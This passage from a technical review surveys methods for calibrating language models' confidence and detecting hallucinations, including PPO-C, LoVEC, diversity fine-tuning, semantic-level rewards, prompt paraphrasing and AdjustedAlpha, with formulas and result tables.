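Slocum and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B model in this way after SFT and measured the probabilities of the answer letters on TruthfulQA and MMLU. With α = β, the model was clearly less well calibrated than after SFT. Raising α made it better calibrated than the SFT model, with similar accuracy.

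This supports the view that tuning had sharpened the probabilities too much, but it doesn't show that fixing them requires retraining. In theory, the new optimum is the ordinary one raised to the power β/α, so for a one-letter answer, applying a temperature of α/β to the finished model would give the same result. The method should have more of an advantage in longer text, where per-token temperature can't reproduce it, but the calibration test doesn't cover longer text.

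### Correcting the reward for stated confidence

Leng and colleagues developed two remedies for reward models that favour high stated confidence. The first, PPO-M, trains the reward model further on preferred and rejected answers, each with a high and a low confidence attached. It minimizes

−log σ[R(preferred, high) − R(preferred, low)] − log σ[R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high)]

where R is the reward and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. The reward model learns to favour high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones.

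The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during tuning:

reward = r + 2 × (r − r̄) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of these rewards, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. A confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward if the answer scores one point above average and subtracts 0.8 if it scores one point below.

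The table gives results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first. The third row is a control that used the same confidence prompts as PPO-M but kept the original reward model.

| | CommonsenseQA, ECE | CommonsenseQA, AUROC | SciQ, ECE | SciQ, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 0.208 | 0.589 | 0.093 | 0.607 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.173 | 0.582 | 0.068 | 0.651 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 0.222 | 0.511 | 0.096 | 0.505 |
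| PPO-M | 0.121 | 0.557 | 0.027 | 0.612 |
| PPO-C | 0.046 | 0.584 | 0.032 | 0.589 |

PPO-M and PPO-C both greatly reduced the calibration error, but neither clearly improved the ranking over ordinary PPO, and both made it worse on SciQ. They did better in some other tests. For example, when Mistral 7B reasoned before answering SciQ questions, AUROC was 0.579 under ordinary PPO, 0.658 with PPO-M and 0.695 with PPO-C.

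The rewards may limit the improvement. Under PPO-C, the reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so if answers of some kind usually score above average, the model maximizes its reward by stating a confidence of 1, even if 30% of those answers are false. Neither method uses correctness labels, so a false answer that people like still counts as good.

### Training stated confidence inside long answers

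*LoVEC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence of a long answer. It is the only one of these training methods tested on long text, but it scores whole sentences rather than individual claims.

A fact-checking model first gives each sentence a factuality score f between 0 and 1. Apart from constants, the reward for a stated confidence c is

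f × log(c) + (1 − f) × log(1 − c)

The expected reward is highest when the confidence c equals f. If f is 0.7, the expected reward is −0.61 at a confidence of 0.7, compared with −0.69 at 0.5 and −0.76 at 0.9. Unlike the linear reward in PPO-C, this one encourages intermediate confidence values.

One version of the method uses reinforcement learning with this reward. Another uses DPO on pairs with identical sentences, where the preferred copy has the fact-checker's scores and the rejected copy has random wrong ones. DPO doesn't need the fact-checker during training, but it treats a score of 7 and a score of 0 as equally wrong when the right score is 8.

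The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B and tested them on three sets of long answers. They report better calibration than sampling-based methods at 20 times the speed. In one test, the models rated sentences in a fixed text, so differences between models couldn't come from what each had written.

A confidence score for a whole sentence can't show which of its claims is false. A score of 0.8 may be exactly right for a sentence with four true claims and one false one. Reinforcement learning also trains the sentences themselves, so a model could get a higher reward by writing only safe, uninformative statements. The researchers added a reward for informativeness to counter this.

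### Training samples to vary when the answer is wrong

Two methods from 2026 aim to make sampling agreement more informative. Their experiments cover only short answers.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) addresses errors that a model repeats. Llama 3 8B gave the same answer all ten times on about 12% of the SQuAD questions it got wrong. The paper's version of SFT trains the model to maximize the average log-probability of several paraphrases of each correct answer. Its version of DPO uses a list of varied paraphrases as the preferred response and a list of near-identical ones as the rejected response.

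The experiments used three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches. The signal was semantic entropy over nine samples. The table gives AUROC averaged over the nine model-dataset pairs and accuracy averaged over the three models.

| Further training | AUROC | Accuracy on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
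| None | 0.712 | 65% |
| Ordinary SFT | 0.736 | 55% |
| Varied SFT | 0.749 | 58% |
| Varied DPO | 0.746 | 66% |
| Varied SFT, then varied DPO | 0.761 | 58% |

About half of the largest gain also appeared with ordinary SFT, which doesn't use paraphrases. Varied DPO alone gives the best trade-off because it raises AUROC by 0.034 without reducing accuracy.

Training a model on paraphrases of correct answers also teaches it to contradict itself when it is wrong, possibly because it learns to start its answers in different ways. If it has learned a fact well, it should give that fact however the answer starts, but if it hasn't, a new opening may lead to a different answer. For example, before training, one model answered "Orange" every time to a question about the Broncos' uniforms in Super Bowl 50, which were white. After training, it gave several wrong colours, including deep blue and black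 and gold.

This may recover less of the original uncertainty than the gain in the table suggests. In a further test, Li and colleagues used the trained models' semantic entropy to detect errors in the original models' answers. The average AUROC was 0.692, slightly below the 0.712 that the original models achieved with their own samples. AUROC was higher than the original for Qwen on all three datasets but mostly lower for Llama and Mistral. Part of the gain in the table may therefore come from the trained models making different errors that are easier to detect.

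Raising the sampling temperature was not a good substitute. For the original models, average AUROC was 0.712 at a temperature of 0.8, 0.710 at 1.0, and 0.704 at 1.2 with 12 samples.

The other method rewards agreement directly. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, had a model write eight answers to each question and gave each answer the reward

Q + λ × [Q × a + (1 − Q) × (1 − a)]

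Q is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a is the share of the other seven answers that mean the same thing as it does. A right answer receives a higher reward when more of the others agree with it, and a wrong answer receives a higher reward when fewer do. The weight λ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training.

The researchers trained the models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts. They tested the models on HotpotQA and three other datasets, using 16 samples per question. The table gives averages over the four datasets, with ECE first and AUROC second.

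| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruct model | 0.173 / 0.747 | 0.259 / 0.788 | 0.201 / 0.743 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.186 / 0.767 | 0.258 / 0.782 | 0.206 / 0.748 |
| Reward for correctness and agreement | 0.108 / 0.834 | 0.111 / 0.868 | 0.130 / 0.805 |

Rewarding correctness alone changed little, but adding the agreement term to the reward improved both measures in all three models. Taking more samples from the original model helped less. On HotpotQA, going from eight samples to 32 raised the original Llama's AUROC from 0.69 to 0.74, while the trained model reached 0.90 with eight.

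Yu and colleagues also fitted a classifier that predicts correctness from features such as the overlap in wording between the samples. With this classifier, the original Llama model had about the same ECE as the trained model (0.029 compared with 0.031) but a lower AUROC (0.750 compared with 0.792). Good calibration was therefore possible without changing Llama, but the better ranking required different samples.

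The AUROC figures probably overstate somewhat how well semantic entropy detects wrong answers. A question counted as right only if at least half of its 16 sampled answers were right. If no answer reaches half, the question counts as wrong even if the most common answer is right, so questions with scattered samples, which have high entropy, are almost certain to be labelled wrong. This affects the original models too, but it makes the paper's comparison with methods that train stated confidence less fair, because those methods were judged on a single answer.

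### Varying the prompt

Repeated samples from one prompt measure only how much the answers vary for that wording. A tuned model might give 1958 as a painter's birth year in all ten samples, then give 1957 in all ten when the question is reworded. Agreement is 1 within each set but 0.5 when the two sets are pooled.

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. They drew 12 answers per question, either all from one wording or two from each of six paraphrases. Their uncertainty score was the total variance of the answers' embeddings. They call their results calibration, but they measure AUROC.

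| | One wording | Six wordings |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, base | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| TriviaQA, chat | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Natural Questions, base | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Natural Questions, chat | 0.681 | 0.731 |

Paraphrasing hardly helped the base model but closed about half of the gap between it and the chat model. This suggests that a good part of the chat model's uncertainty was still there but didn't show up with a single wording. GPT-3.5 also improved, from 0.835 to 0.864 on TriviaQA.

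The researchers also used the score to measure how much of the variation came from wording. With two paraphrases and six answers to each, differences between paraphrases should make up 17% of the variance if wording has no effect. On TriviaQA, they made up 34% in the base model and 38% in the chat model, which means both were sensitive to wording, the chat model only slightly more than the base model.

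The original gap between the base and chat versions may be a different size in other models. In Cox and colleagues' 7B model, the chat version started well behind the base version, but Tomani and colleagues found that semantic entropy ranked TriviaQA answers better after RLHF in Llama 2 70B. The two studies differ in both model size and uncertainty score.

Rewording a request for a biography would probably also change which topics the model covers, so any given claim would be missing from more of the samples. It would make more sense to turn each claim into a question, such as "How many Grammys has Madonna won?", and reword the question. This still wouldn't detect an error that the model repeats however the question is worded.

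### Combining signals

*Atomic Calibration* tested combinations of signals on individual claims. Its simplest method is a weighted average of agreement A and the model's self-rating B:

C = αA + (1 − α)B

The weight α here has nothing to do with the one used in preference tuning. An average of 0.5 can come from scores of 0.4 and 0.6, or from 0 and 1, where the signals disagree completely. The AdjustedAlpha method takes this into account by changing the weight to α + γ(B − A), where γ is a small constant such as 0.1. Substituting the new weight into the average gives

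C′ = C − γ(A − B)²

The method subtracts a penalty for disagreement between scores. With γ = 0.1, scores of 0.4 and 0.6 give 0.496, while scores of 0 and 1 give 0.4.

Suppose the false claim about 20 Grammys has an agreement of 1.0 and a self-rating of 0.5, while the true claim about Madonna's birthplace has an agreement of 0.8 and a self-rating of 0.9. Agreement alone ranks the false claim higher. Averaging the two signals with equal weights gives the false claim 0.75 and the true claim 0.85, which reverses the ranking. The penalty then lowers the scores to 0.725 and 0.849, widening the gap from 0.1 to 0.124.

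The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B on biographies.

| Signal | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement alone | 0.831 | 0.100 |
| Self-rating alone | 0.711 | 0.268 |
| Weighted average | 0.844 | 0.109 |
| AdjustedAlpha | 0.852 | 0.041 |

The self-rating is a much weaker signal than agreement, but adding it still improves the ranking. The gain is larger on WildHallu, where the two signals are about equally good and combining them with AdjustedAlpha raises AUROC from 0.820 for agreement alone to 0.883.

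The large improvement in ECE on biographies is harder to interpret. With γ = 0.1, the penalty cannot exceed 0.1 and is much smaller for most claims, so it probably does not explain the whole fall from 0.109 to 0.041. The researchers chose the constants using a separate validation set, and different choices for the two methods may explain the rest. Agreement alone was not fitted in this way, and recalibrating it on the same data might also have removed much of its error. The increase in AUROC is better evidence that the self-rating adds information.

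Two signals of different kinds help more than two of the same kind because their errors overlap less. If two signals each have noise with variance v and correlation ρ, the noise in their average has variance

v × (1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging two signals removes only 5% of the noise variance when their noise has a correlation of 0.9, compared with 40% when the correlation is 0.2. *Atomic Calibration* found that confidence scores from different ways of asking the model correlated more strongly with one another than with agreement, and that combining two ways of asking didn't improve calibration.

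Agreement between samples was lowest in the middle of an answer, where samples tend to cover different details, and higher at the beginning and end, where they often make the same general statements. The confidence the model reported when asked fell steadily towards the end. Averaging the two signals can reduce these differences, but it can't detect a false claim that appears in every sample and also gets a high self-rating.

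### What the remedies cost

Rescaling doesn't affect accuracy because it doesn't change the answers, but training with the agreement reward can produce less accurate answers than training for correctness alone. On HotpotQA, Yu and colleagues' Llama model got 27% right with the agreement reward and 31% with the correctness reward, up from 19% for the original model. One possible reason is that the reward formula can favor wrong answers. If one of eight answers is right and the seven wrong ones all differ, the right answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets λ, so wrong answers get more when λ exceeds 1. When the researchers used the agreement term alone, accuracy fell to about 3%.

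The separate entropy weight also reduced accuracy when Slocum and colleagues' models had only one attempt. With α/β at 1.2, accuracy on the easier GSM8K problems was 22%, compared with 34% for ordinary DPO and 16% for the DPO model sampled at a temperature of 1.2.

The methods based on agreement still require a lot of computation. Comparing every pair among 16 short answers takes 120 judgements. Yu and colleagues found that a simple measure of word overlap could replace the judge with little effect on average ECE, but AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.06. For a biography with 25 claims, the combination in *Atomic Calibration* requires 20 more biographies, 500 checks of whether a biography supports a claim, and 25 self-ratings. LoVEC avoids these extra steps because the model writes its confidence along with the answer.

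The choice also depends on access to the model:

| Remedy | Access needed | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling of token probabilities | Token probabilities | Some labelled claims, or a base model |
| Training methods | Model weights | Preferences, correct answers or a fact-checker |
| Prompt variation | Text only | None |
| Agreement combined with self-rating | Text only | Some labelled claims to fit the weights |

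Users of a closed model can vary the prompt and combine signals even if the provider hides token probabilities. One way to combine signals, multiplying agreement by the self-rating, requires no labels. For Llama 3 8B, this product had an AUROC of 0.841 on biographies and 0.870 on WildHallu. It achieved about half of AdjustedAlpha's gain on biographies and most of it on WildHallu. However, the product isn't a reliable probability, because its ECE ranged from 0.074 to 0.134 across the three datasets.
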